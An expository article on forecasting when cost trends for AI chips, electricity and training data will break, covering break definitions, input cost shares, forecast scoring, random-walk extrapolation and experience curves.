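# Forecasting when cost trends for AI chips, energy and data will break

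## What counts as a break in the cost of AI's inputs

Building a large artificial intelligence (AI) model takes specialised chips, electricity and data, each with its own price history. Such prices often follow a trend for years and then depart from it, either because a long decline slows or stops or because a nearly steady price starts to climb. The causes are often known beforehand. Engineers can know that a manufacturing technique is nearing a physical limit, and buyers can see that factories are not keeping up with orders. Knowing the cause may not be enough to predict when a trend will break, and finding out whether it is requires some agreement on what counts as a break.

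A *break* is a lasting change in the level or growth rate of a cost series, as opposed to ordinary noise or a short spike. *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change* (Eklund, Kapetanios and Price, 2013) defines structural change, the econometric term, as irregular, discrete and permanent. Permanence is a demanding test for a price, which can stay high for six years and then come back down. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) uses a looser definition. It divides a series into regimes, periods in which the underlying coefficients stay the same, and a break date marks the end of a regime. Each regime must fill a minimum fraction of the record. If the minimum is 15%, a two-year change would count as a regime in a ten-year record but only as a spike in a fifty-year one. Anyone who announces a break therefore has to state the period under study and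 how long a change must last to qualify.

### The three inputs and their units

The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar processors. For a developer that buys them, the useful measure is *price-performance*, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. A developer that rents them pays a *rental rate*, the price of using one processor for an hour. Quoted rates usually refer to a particular model, such as Nvidia's H100, because a newer chip does more work in an hour.

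Data centres, which house these chips, pay for electricity by the kilowatt-hour. In some markets they also pay, directly or through their supplier, for capacity, which is a generator's promise to be available when demand peaks. Capacity is usually priced in dollars per megawatt per day. The two prices can diverge, since energy may be cheap on most days of a year in which capacity is scarce.

Data has no comparable unit. Developers have collected much of their training text from the public web without paying for it. When they do pay, publishers and other archive owners charge licence fees, often a lump sum for a body of work over several years. Contractors charge by the item or the hour for human-made examples, such as model answers or worked solutions from specialists. Two licences seldom cover the same thing, so it is much harder to build a price series for data than for chips.

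All of these are prices per unit, and a unit price can fall while the total bill rises. Growth in total spending is therefore not evidence of a break in the price of computing. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the hardware and energy cost of the final training run of a frontier model (one of the ten most compute-intensive at its release) had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. On the price-performance trend it adopted, a fixed amount of computing was meanwhile getting about 28% cheaper each year, so the cost rose because developers were buying far more computing. According to *Data Insights*, a collection of short analyses by the research organisation Epoch AI, the developer Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

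### What each input weighs in the total

How much a break matters to a developer depends on the input's share of the developer's total cost. If that share is *s* and the input's price changes by a factor *k*, total cost changes by a factor of 1 + *s*(*k* − 1), provided the developer keeps buying the same amounts.

Cottier and colleagues estimated the historical shares from four models (GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra), including the experiments as well as the final training run. For hardware, they counted only the value it lost during that work. Hardware made up 47–64% of the cost, research staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. They left out the cost of buying data.

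Newer estimates put electricity's share of the cost a little higher, partly because they leave out staff. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours to train Grok 4, at a cost of $490 million. These totals are rough because xAI's public statements were vague. At the 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI allows for, the electricity cost between $25 million and $62 million, or 5–13% of the total. Epoch AI estimates that a typical American data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year. Its inputs (8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, equipment running at 71% of capacity, 14% extra for cooling and other overheads) imply about $590 million for electricity, or 7%, with no separate item for capacity payments. Cottier also works at Epoch AI, so these figures are not fully independent of his. *How much does a GW of data center capacity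 actually cost* gives a rough outside check, citing the brokerage Bernstein's estimate of about $1.3 billion a year for electricity at a site of the same size, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The higher price explains most of the gap.

Doubling the price of electricity would therefore add about 7% to the data centre's yearly cost, while doubling the price of hardware would have added 47–64% to the development cost of the four older models. Power still matters despite its small share of the cost, because a data centre that cannot get a grid connection cannot run, whatever the price of electricity. Cottier and colleagues warned that trouble securing supplies might hold developers back.

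There is no good figure for data's share of spending. Epoch AI broke down the 2025 spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into computing, staff and a remainder, but did not list data separately. The remainder was 27% of MiniMax's expenses in the first nine months of the year and 15% of Z.ai's in the first half. If the two companies count data purchases in the remainder, data's share is at most those percentages, and probably well below them, because the remainder must also include many ordinary business expenses.

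These shares all depend on what counts as "training". Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of models that it released. The ratio of chip to electricity costs is roughly the same whether training means all of this computing or only the final runs, because every processor-hour uses power, but the shares for staff and data can be much larger or smaller. Company accounts cover even more costs. The figures for the first half of 2026 in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) imply that computing made up about 53% of operating costs, including the computing that serves customers.

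### The shapes of a break

Analysts usually plot costs as logarithms. A cost that starts at 100 and falls by 20% every year goes to 80, then 64, then 51.2. The yearly drops shrink from 20 to 16 to 12.8, so the curve flattens on an ordinary chart, and a reader may mistake this for a slower rate of decline. The natural logarithm of the same cost falls by 0.223 every year, which makes a straight line. The slope of that line is the *drift*, the average yearly change in the logarithm of the cost, and a change in drift appears as a kink.

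Actual costs scatter around the trend line, so one expensive model well above it is weak evidence of a break. Cottier and colleagues fitted a line to the training costs of 41 models, and it explained 58% of the variation in the logarithm of cost. Leaving out the models that Google had trained on its own chips raised the estimated growth rate from 2.4-fold to about 3-fold a year, so a change in which models an analyst includes can look like a change in the trend.

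The invented series below starts with the same 20% decline in every column. Something happens after year 3 in all but the first.

| Year | No break | Level shift | Change of slope | Turning point | Spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 3 | 51.2 | 51.2 | 51.2 | 51.2 | 51.2 |
| 4 | 41.0 | 61.4 | 48.6 | 56.3 | 61.4 |
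| 5 | 32.8 | 49.2 | 46.2 | 62.0 | 32.8 |
| 6 | 26.2 | 39.3 | 43.9 | 68.1 | 26.2 |
| 7 | 21.0 | 31.5 | 41.7 | 75.0 | 21.0 |

In symbols, let *C*ₜ be the cost in year *t* and τ the last year on the old trend. Leaving noise aside,

ln *C*ₜ = *a* + *μt* up to year τ, and

ln *C*ₜ = *a* + *μτ* + *δ* + *μ′*(*t* − τ) afterwards,

where *μ* is the old drift, *μ′* the new one and *δ* a one-time jump. In a pure level shift the drift stays the same and *δ* is not zero. Here the price jumps to one and a half times its old path (*δ* = 0.405) and then goes on falling by 20% a year. In a change of slope the drift differs, in this case because the yearly fall shrinks to 5%. A *turning point* is a change of slope in which the drift also changes sign, so that a falling series starts to rise or a rising one to fall. The spike leaves both coefficients where they were, and by the definition above it is no break.

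In year 4, a forecaster working in real time could not have distinguished the level shift, the spike and the turning point by price alone. The level shift and the spike are both at 61.4, and the turning point is at 56.3. A year later, the prices are 49.2, 32.8 and 62.0, respectively. As Eklund and colleagues point out, standard statistical tests cannot detect very recent breaks either, because they set aside 5–15% of the observations at the end of the record.

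Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing faster in 2023. This slowdown is a break in the quantity of computing sold, which alone is weak evidence about the cost of each unit.

### Production cost and market price

A chip's manufacturing cost and its price are different series. The price also includes the profit margins of everyone along the supply chain, which widen when buyers compete for too few chips. Cottier and colleagues estimated that an H100 cost $5,346 to manufacture. An overview listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* in November 2026 put AI chips at tens of thousands of dollars each, with demand still ahead of supply. If an H100 sold for $30,000, its manufacturing cost doubled and the seller added the whole dollar increase to the price, the price would rise by less than a fifth. Bernstein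 estimates that the foundry, which fabricates the chips, receives only 2.5–3% of the cost of building a data centre around Nvidia's GB200 systems. It also estimates that if the buyer used custom chips whose designers took margins of around 50%, the same money would pay for nearly 19% more racks of equipment.

A price can break from its trend while production cost stays on trend, because the seller's margin has changed. A seller can also absorb a break in production cost, so buyers never notice it. The two can also break at different times. A physical limit on manufacturing affects production cost, usually over years, whereas a shortage can raise margins within months.

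The cost of a chip also depends on who is paying. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. Cottier and colleagues estimated that its 2021 TPU cost $2,203 to manufacture and that a comparable GPU sold for $12,119. They used a figure in between, because neither was quite what Google paid. Their estimates of training costs were about twice as high, on average, when based on public rental prices instead of purchase prices, but both methods showed nearly the same growth rate.

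A change in how costs are calculated can look like a break in the trend. Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion for the one-gigawatt data centre rises to about $13 billion if the servers last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. Its previous calculation gave $10.8 million per megawatt, compared with $8.5 million now. The difference comes from a larger facility, different servers and updated inputs, so the two figures reflect a change of method and don't show a cost trend.

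### Four questions, and how to score a date

Asking whether a cost trend will break involves four questions: whether it will break within a stated period, in which direction, when, and by how much. Almost any price trend breaks eventually, so a forecast without a deadline can never be proved wrong. A forecaster may be able to answer some of these questions but not others. For example, someone who knows that demand is outgrowing factory capacity has good reason to expect a higher price but may not know whether it will come next spring or in three years.

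Some dated forecasts assume that no break will come before the date they give. Cottier and colleagues extended the 2.4-fold growth rate from GPT-4's $40 million and projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027.

The way to score a forecast of when a break will happen depends on the form of the forecast. If it gives a single date, the error is the time between that date and the actual one, with a sign to show whether the forecast was early or late. If it gives a window, scoring only hits and misses would reward forecasters for naming very wide windows, so the interval score adds a penalty for width to a penalty for missing. For a window given with 80% confidence, the score is its width in years plus ten times the number of years by which the actual date falls outside it, and lower is better. A window of 2027 to 2029 scores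 2 if the break comes in 2028 and 12 if it comes in 2030. A window of 2025 to 2035 scores 10 in both cases.

The third way is to give a probability that the break comes by a certain year. The usual score for such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 for a break and 0 for none. A forecast of a 70% chance of a break by the end of 2028 scores 0.09 if the break comes in time and 0.49 if it does not. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher average would have done better to do that.

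Most published forecasts of cost breaks give no probabilities, and many give only a vague window, so comparing them requires a cruder method. A *timing record* lists four things for each dated forecast: when the forecaster made it, the date or window it gave, the actual date of the break, and whether the direction was right. Here are three imaginary forecasts for the turning-point column above, with the break dated to the first year on the new path.

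| Made in | Forecast | Actual date | Direction right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | Price starts rising in year 2 | Year 4 | Yes |
| Year 1 | Price starts falling faster in year 4 | Year 4 | No |
| Year 3 | Price starts rising in years 4–6 | Year 4 | Yes |

The forecast from year 1 got the date exactly right but would have ruined anyone who acted on it. The one from year 3 was right on both counts but gave at most a year's notice, which is too little for planning a factory. The record therefore includes the *forecast origin*, the date on which the forecaster made the forecast and after which no new information may enter it. If the forecast date passes without a break, the entry for the actual date is "none", because leaving out false alarms would make forecasters look more accurate than they are. Forecasts whose dates are still in the future stay open.

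The actual date of a break is often an estimate as well. Casini and Perron note that analysts can date a large break more precisely than a small one, and that some methods, on awkward data, produce a range of possible dates as long as the whole data series. When the range is wide, the record should include it, and a forecast that falls inside it cannot count as a miss.

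## What it takes to forecast the date of a break

*Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks* (Castle, Fawcett and Hendry, 2011) sets out six conditions that must all hold to forecast the date of a break reliably, rather than by luck. The paper is mainly concerned with level shifts, but the conditions apply to any break. It illustrates them with the tsunami that struck the coasts of the Indian Ocean in December 2004 and the financial crisis that began in 2007, taking the tsunami first because people disagree less about its causes than about those of economic events.

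### Six conditions

The break must be predictable, which means its causes must appear early enough for a forecast to be useful. Off the west coast of Sumatra, where one plate of the Earth's crust slides beneath another, a release of tension caused an undersea earthquake, which raised the tsunami. Geologists can work out which parts of a fault are under growing stress, so such earthquakes are potentially predictable, though only within a wide range of dates. The financial crisis also had causes that built up slowly, such as subprime mortgages and high leverage, but other causes were decisions that could have gone the other way. Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, whereas Bear Stearns, another failing investment bank, had merged with JPMorgan a few months earlier.

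Information about the causes of a break must also exist. Nobody had information that would have helped predict the Sumatra earthquake, though later research found that the stress in the region could have been measured.

The forecaster must have that information when making the forecast. After the earthquake, instruments like those already used in the Pacific could have warned people of the wave, but the Indian Ocean had none. A satellite measured the wave two hours after it started, but nobody analysed the data until days later. In the financial crisis, some warning signs may have been visible in time, but the massive loans that banks kept off their balance sheets came to light only afterwards.

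The other three conditions concern the model. It must use the information, the forecaster needs a workable way to choose it before the break, and its forecasts must be accurate enough to use, with a reliable estimate of their error. For tsunamis, physics lets forecasters meet most of these conditions. Given the location and force of the shock, a warning centre can forecast when and where the wave will land with fairly small margins of error. Economists have no equivalent to this physics, and they disagree about how to choose a model. Castle and colleagues, who favour an automated method, consider that choice one of the smaller difficulties. For economic breaks, Castle and colleagues expect very wide margins of error on whether a break will come, when, in which direction and how large it will be, with no reliable measure of how wide those margins are.

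How many of the conditions a forecaster can meet depends on when the forecast is made. A year before the tsunami, a forecaster would not have met the second condition. Just after the earthquake, a forecaster with the Pacific's instruments could have met all six, but could have given only hours of warning. That is enough time to clear a beach, but it would do little for a data-centre developer who has to order equipment years ahead.

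### Ordinary forces and outside causes

Castle and colleagues divide the useful information into two sets: the regular forces that economists usually model, such as prices, incomes and interest rates, and the causes of sudden shifts, which may come from law, politics, technology, war or geology. In Britain, for example, the demand for money depended on prices, incomes and the return on other assets. The Banking Act of 1984 then allowed banks to pay interest on sight deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, and the demand for money changed even at the same prices and incomes. A forecaster could not have foreseen this from data on prices and incomes, and would have had to follow what Parliament was doing.

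If *J* stands for the regular information and *K* for the outside causes, the expected value of a series in the next period is

*h*₀(*J*) + *h*₁(*K*),

where *h*₀ stays the same over time and *h*₁ is zero except when a shift occurs. A model fitted to ordinary years can therefore fit them very well and contain nothing at all about breaks.

Economists often explain a break in one variable, *y*, by a change in another, *x*. Castle and colleagues point out that *x* must then have had a break too. To forecast the break in *y*, a forecaster has to either forecast the break in *x* or observe it, and observing it helps only if *y* responds with a delay. If a jump in the price of memory chips always raised the price of AI processors six months later, anyone who saw the jump would have six months' notice. Someone who needed two years' notice would still have to forecast a break, this time in the price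 of memory chips.

The link between the two variables may also change. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) compares two British recessions. In the early 1990s output fell by 2%, and unemployment rose from 7% to 10%. In 2008–9 output fell by 6%, but unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%, after the Bank of England cut interest rates sharply. A forecaster who foresaw the second fall in output exactly but relied on the earlier relationship would have predicted that unemployment would rise far more than it did.

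A link between two variables can also appear where there was none. Castle and colleagues simulated a series that began to depend on a second variable only at the break. Every usable model missed the first observation after the break by about four standard deviations of the noise. One of those models had included the second variable all along, but gave it no weight because it had no effect before the break.

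In 2011 Castle and colleagues admitted that they had "no positive and clear-cut economic examples" of anyone forecasting a break before it happened. They nevertheless thought it worth trying, partly because fifty years of research and data collection had greatly improved forecasts of volcanic eruptions. In *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) still called the shocks that took British inflation above 9% in 2022 "essentially unpredictable", and focused on correcting forecasts once a break has begun.

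Economists have also been poor at forecasting recessions. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) examined 153 recessions, defined as years of falling output, in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. In April of the year before, the average private-sector forecast anticipated only 5 of them. In October of the recession year, it still missed 35. The International Monetary Fund did about equally badly. Forecasters may have lacked the data or the models, or they may have feared that a wrong alarm would hurt them more than a correct one would help. They underestimated booms too, which An and colleagues take as some support for the first explanation. Recoveries seem easier to forecast than recessions, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn*, a short review of research. That is plausible, since forecasters in a recession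 already know that output is below normal and only have to predict when it will recover.

### When a known driver reaches a limit

Some breaks happen without an earlier break in another variable, because ordinary movements carry a variable over a threshold. Castle and colleagues give the example of a bank whose net worth (its assets minus what it owes depositors) is less than 5% of its assets. If its loans lose 5% of their value, it is bankrupt and has to close, even though the fall may be little larger than usual. Demand that grows steadily towards a fixed capacity is similar, and the date it reaches capacity can be calculated from its current level and growth rate.

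Let *x* be demand today, *c* the limit and *g* the growth rate in logarithms. After *t* years demand is *x*e^(*gt*). Setting this equal to *c* and taking logarithms gives the waiting time

*T* = ln(*c*/*x*)/*g*.

If the limit could lie anywhere between *c* and *u* times *c*, the latest date is ln(*uc*/*x*)/*g*, and the dates spread over

ln(*u*)/*g* years.

The spread does not depend on today's demand, so it is the same whether the limit is near or far. An error in measuring today's demand has the same effect as an error in the limit.

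When demand grows slowly, the date of a break can be harder to forecast even if the limit is better known. If demand grows fourfold a year (*g* = ln 4, or 1.386) and the limit is uncertain by a factor of ten, the spread in the forecast date is 2.303/1.386, or about 1.7 years. If demand grows by 10% a year (*g* = 0.0953) and the limit is uncertain by only a factor of two, the spread is 0.693/0.0953, or about 7 years.

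By contrast, an error in the growth rate shifts the date by more years when the limit is further off. The formula divides by *g*, so a growth rate 10% higher than expected shortens the wait by about 10%. The table below gives the waiting time in years for the same two cases. The fast-growing demand starts at a hundredth of the best estimate of the limit, and the slow-growing demand starts at half.

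| What is uncertain | Demand growing fourfold a year | Demand growing 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| The limit (by a factor of 10; by a factor of 2) | 2.5–4.2 | 3.6–10.9 |
| The growth rate (3- to 5-fold; 5% to 15%) | 2.9–4.2 | 5.0–14.2 |
| Both | 2.1–5.2 | 2.5–21.3 |

A forecast of "between two and a half and twenty-one years" would not help anyone plan a power station. Forecasters have nevertheless used the method on the limits of chip manufacturing and on the supply of training text. Cottier and colleagues' projection of a $1 billion training run has the same form, but it dates a cost milestone rather than a limit. At their main growth rate, costs take 3.7 years to rise from GPT-4's level to $1 billion. Excluding models trained on Google's chips gives a faster growth rate and shortens this to 2.9 years, so the choice of sample alone moves the date by nine months.

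Growth can also change before demand reaches the limit. If the fourfold growth in the first case slowed to twofold after two years, demand would reach the limit after 4.6 years instead of 3.3. If the 10% growth slowed to 3% after three years, it would take nearly 17 years instead of 7, and if growth stopped, demand would never reach the limit. Growth is quite likely to slow near a limit, because scarcity raises the price and buyers then economise. The price may start to rise well before demand reaches capacity, so even a correct date for the limit can be too late to predict the price rise.

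Limits move as well, since suppliers add capacity. If capacity grows at rate *k*, the waiting time becomes ln(*c*/*x*)/(*g* − *k*), so the date depends on the small difference between two growth rates. If demand is at 80% of capacity and grows by 10% a year, it catches up in four years when capacity grows by 4% a year, in six years at 6%, and in twelve at 8%. To give a date that a buyer could act on, a forecaster would have to know suppliers' planned growth to within about a percentage point.

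### Drivers and triggers

A *driver* is a cause that pushes a cost towards a break, such as demand growing faster than capacity. A *trigger* is the event that sets the date, such as a court ruling, an auction result or a plant opening. In the bank example, thin net worth is the driver and a fall in the value of the bank's loans is the trigger. As net worth shrinks, a smaller fall is enough to close the bank, so more events could do it. A forecaster who measures the driver well can therefore be right that the danger is growing without knowing which event will come first.

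In *Predictable Financial Crises*, Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) measured how well a driver predicts timing. Using data on 42 countries from 1950 to 2016, they identified years when lending to businesses or households had grown very fast over the previous three years and share or house prices had also risen sharply. In an average year, a country had a 4% chance of entering a financial crisis. After a boom in business lending and share prices, the chance was 13% within one year and 45% within three. After a boom in household lending and house prices, it was 14% within one year and 37% within three. When neither lending nor asset prices were high, the three-year chance was about 7%.

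This is much better than guessing, but it is a poor guide to the date. A forecaster who predicted a crisis in the year after each business boom would have been wrong about seven times in eight. Three years at 13% each would add up to 34%, which is less than the actual three-year risk, so the risk must have been higher in the second and third years than in the first. The United States met the household criteria every year from 2002 to 2006 and had its crisis in 2007, so a three-year warning from 2002 would have expired two years too early. Greenwood and colleagues made these estimates with hindsight, but they got similar results when they used only earlier data to decide what counted as fast growth, and when they stopped the analysis before 2008.

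Some triggers, such as auctions and contract expiries, happen on a known date, so the hard part is predicting the outcome. The Brier score on the outcome is the proper test for these, and the forecaster should get no credit for naming the day. For a mine that is running out or a fault under growing stress, the outcome is fairly clear but the date is uncertain, so the proper test is the interval score on the date. When Parliament has passed a law but not yet brought it into force, only the size of its effect is left to forecast.

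Scheduled triggers also concentrate the chance of a break on a few dates. Suppose a yearly auction has a 30% chance each time of producing a much higher price. The chance of a break by the third auction is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, and the break can come only on one of the three auction days. A forecast that spread this chance smoothly over three years would hide those dates, but a buyer who knew them could sign a contract the week before an auction.

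### Forecasts that change the outcome

People who believe a forecast may act on it, which can prevent the break. Castle and colleagues compare this to a driver who has the car's brakes repaired and soon afterwards makes a successful emergency stop. The driver would not complain to the garage that no accident had happened. Before 2000, organisations repaired computer systems that stored years as two digits and would have read "00" as 1900, and most of the failures that many people had feared did not occur. Suppliers can also prevent a break in prices. If chipmakers believe a forecast of a shortage in three years and can build a factory in two, they may prevent the shortage.

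Belief can also bring a break forward. Obstfeld (1994), in *The Logic of Currency Crises*, models a government that holds the price of gold fixed by selling from a finite stockpile. Because everyone knows that the gold will run out and that the price will then rise, speculators buy what is left before it runs out. If they buy too early, the gold is worth less in private hands than they paid for it. If they wait too long, the price will jump when the stockpile runs out, so each of them will try to buy just before the others. Only one date avoids both a loss and a jump. If demand falls by α% for each 1% rise in price and the real interest rate is *r*, that date is 1/(*r*α) years before the stockpile would have run out at the usual rate of sales.

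Suppose the stockpile would last 30 years, the interest rate is 5% and α is 2. Speculators then buy the remaining third of the gold in year 20. A forecaster who divided the stockpile by yearly sales would identify the right cause but predict the break ten years too late, because speculators can do the same calculation and buy before the gold runs out.

The economist Paul Krugman had applied this reasoning to fixed exchange rates in 1979, with a central bank's foreign reserves in place of the gold. Obstfeld argues that it explains little about the European currency crises of 1992–93, because governments with access to world capital markets can borrow more reserves. In his own models, investors who expect a devaluation demand higher interest rates, which raise the government's costs until it devalues a currency it could otherwise have defended. The same economic conditions can therefore lead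 to a crisis or not, depending on what investors expect, so a forecaster cannot derive a date from the conditions alone. Rebelo and Vegh (2006), in *When Is It Optimal to Abandon a Fixed Exchange Rate?*, add that many central banks gave up a fixed rate while they still had plenty of reserves, so running out of reserves, the limit in the standard model, was often not the reason they gave it up.

If people believe a forecast of a shortage, it can prevent the shortage or hasten it, probably depending on whether suppliers or buyers can act first. Buyers can place orders in a day, but suppliers need the lead time to add capacity. If the predicted shortage is less than one lead time away, the forecast is therefore more likely to start a rush of orders than to prevent the shortage.

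Both effects distort a timing record. A prevented break is recorded as a false alarm, and a hastened one makes the forecast look late, even if the reasoning was sound. One remedy is a conditional forecast, such as "unless suppliers begin building two more factories by the end of 2027, the price will start to rise in 2029 or 2030". If the suppliers do begin building, the forecast is not scored. The forecaster has to state the condition at the forecast origin, in terms that someone else can check. Otherwise any failed prediction could be presented as a successful warning. Prevention could explain few of the errors in the recession data. Of the 13 recessions predicted in the April forecasts, 8 never came. Even if governments had prevented all eight, An and colleagues found that the forecasters had missed another 148.

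## Extrapolating cost trends and experience curves

A forecaster can extend a cost's past trend without knowing what caused it. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) presents a method for doing this that also estimates the likely size of its errors, and tests it on the cost histories of 53 technologies. Because the method uses only past costs, its accuracy is a benchmark for any forecast based on drivers and triggers.

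### A random walk with drift

Let *y*ₜ be the natural logarithm of a cost in year *t*. The basic model is a *random walk with drift*:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ.

Each year the cost changes from the previous year's level by the drift *μ* plus a random amount *n*ₜ, which has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *K*. In this random walk, a bad year affects the cost permanently. If the noise were scattered around a fixed trend line instead, the next year's cost would be back near the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average than the fixed trend line, especially over short horizons.

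To estimate the drift, they average the last *m* yearly changes. The costs in between cancel out, so the average depends only on the first and last cost in the window. If a cost falls from 1,000 to 50 over ten years, the drift is ln(50/1,000)/10, or −0.30, whatever happened on the way. The forecast for τ years ahead starts from today's cost and applies that drift τ times. (Here τ is the length of the forecast.)

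Such a forecast goes wrong for two reasons. Random movements accumulate, and each coming year adds *K*² to the variance (the square of the standard deviation), which makes τ*K*² after τ years. The estimated drift is also a little off, because it is an average of *m* noisy changes and has a variance of *K*²/*m*. The forecast repeats that mistake τ times, which multiplies its variance by τ². Past and future noise are independent, so the two parts add up:

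variance of the error = *K*²(τ + τ²/*m*).

Forecast error comes from accumulated noise and from error in the estimated drift. Over short horizons, most of it is noise. The two contribute equally when the forecast horizon is as long as the window of past data used to estimate the drift, and over longer horizons the drift error is larger.

Take a cost with a drift of −0.30 and a *K* of 0.20, estimated from ten yearly changes. That is a fall of about 26% a year, close to the 28% that Cottier and colleagues adopted for the price of computing. If the noise follows a normal distribution and today's cost is 100, the formula gives these forecasts:

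| Years ahead | Median forecast | 95% range | Chance that the cost is above today's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 49–112 | 8% |
| 3 | 41 | 19–88 | 1% |
| 5 | 22 | 8–65 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 5 | 1–29 | 0.04% |

After one year, the standard deviation of the forecast error is 0.20 × √1.1, or 0.21. The forecast is 0.30 below today's cost, which is 1.43 standard deviations. The chance that the cost will be at least as high as today's is therefore about 8%. After five years, the standard deviation is 0.55, but the forecast is 1.50 below today's cost, or 2.74 standard deviations.

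The small percentages are less reliable than the ranges. The forecaster also has to estimate *K* from ten changes. Using Student's *t* distribution instead of the normal to allow for this raises the one-year chance to about 9% and the five-year chance to about 1%. In real data, years of unusually slow progress also tend to follow one another. With the degree of correlation that Farmer and Lafond needed to match their data, the five-year chance rises to roughly 3%, ten times the first estimate. They also found that technologies with faster progress are noisier. On their fitted line, a drift of −0.30 corresponds to a *K* of about 0.25, which would put the one-year chance at 12% even with normal noise.

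### The hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, from transistors and solar modules to polyester, beer and milk, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For every possible starting year in each record, they estimated the drift from the previous five changes and forecast the cost in every later year up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's own *K* to pool the errors across technologies.

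The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts. The plain formula predicted squared errors only about half as large as the actual ones, and a model with correlated noise accounted for the difference. Beyond about eleven years, costs tended to fall more slowly than forecast, but few records were long enough to test this.

Some of the 53 records contain clear breaks, and the forecast errors include their effect. Farmer and Lafond conclude that breaks happen, but are too small and too rare to make the forecasts useless. The best evidence is a second test, in which they varied the window of past data between 4 and 16 years and found that longer windows gave smaller errors. If drifts had changed often, shorter windows would have done better because they leave out outdated data.

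However, the sample favours this conclusion. A technology whose cost fell for ten years and then rose for ten could fail the test for improvement and be excluded, so the selection used information that a forecaster at the time would not have had. The 13 excluded series include nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol and maize. Farmer and Lafond found that the results held after removing a random half of the 53, but this check does not correct for how the 53 were chosen. About three-quarters of the 53 are chemicals and metals. Many of these records come from a book published in 1972, so they stop before the oil crises of that decade, which raised the cost of making many chemicals.

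### Why the forecast contains no break date

The random walk has the same drift every year, so its median forecast for a falling cost is a straight line on a logarithmic chart and never turns upward. The chance that the cost will be above today's shrinks as the horizon lengthens, whereas someone who thinks a break is coming would expect that chance to grow. The method gives a range of costs for each future date but does not predict when the trend will change.

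One year of rising cost is not a reason to abandon the trend. If the true drift is −0.30 and *K* is 0.20, the cost rises by chance in about one year in fifteen. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such rise is about 50%. If the cost rises by 5% this year after ten years at the average rate, the ten-year drift estimate moves from −0.30 to −0.265, and the forecast annual decline shrinks from 26% to 23%.

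This also makes level shifts harder to define. In a random walk, each year's noise changes the level permanently, so taken literally, the definition would count every year as a small break. In practice, analysts can call a jump a break only if it is much larger than *K*, and a new slope a break only if it persists.

The method is also slow to detect a turning point. If the drift changes from −0.30 to +0.10, then, leaving noise aside, the forecast from a ten-year window still shows falling costs until the eighth year of rising costs. With a five-year window, the forecast shows rising costs from the fourth year, but when no break has occurred, its error variance at a five-year horizon is a third larger than with the ten-year window.

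### Experience curves

Instead of time, a forecaster can use cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. Theodore Wright proposed this in 1936 after studying the cost of building aeroplanes. His rule, which engineers call an *experience curve* or *learning curve*, is

*Y* = *aX*^*b*,

where *Y* is the unit cost, *X* is cumulative production, *a* is the cost of the first unit and *b* is a negative number. The *learning rate* is the percentage by which the cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) gives the usual conversion, learning rate = 1 − 2^*b*, so a *b* of −0.322 means a learning rate of 20%.

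Suppose a factory has made one million units, the latest at $100 each, and has a learning rate of 20%. At two million units the cost is $80, at four million $64 and at eight million $51.20. If the factory keeps making one million a year, it reaches these costs after one, three and seven years. On a chart against time, the decline appears to slow even though the learning rate never changes. If cumulative production instead doubles every two years, the factory reaches the same costs after two, four and six years, and the cost falls by a steady 10.6% a year.

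If cumulative production grows at a constant logarithmic rate *r*, the drift under Wright's law is also constant, at *b* × *r*, so nobody could tell the law from a simple trend in time, which this literature often calls Moore's law. This explains much of what the tests of the two laws have found.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas for forecasting costs, using 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data each. One formula used time, another (Wright's law) used cumulative production, a third used cumulative production a year earlier, and a fourth used only the current year's production, which would capture economies of scale. The other two each combined a pair of these variables. Nagy and colleagues fitted all six to the data before each past date and forecast the later years. Wright's law did best, with the time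 trend close behind. The formula that combined time with cumulative production fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

Production had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology in their database, and Nagy and colleagues point out that there were too few exceptions to tell Moore's law and Wright's law apart. The two laws disagree about a break when production growth changes, so their near tie in forecast accuracy is little help in choosing between them then.

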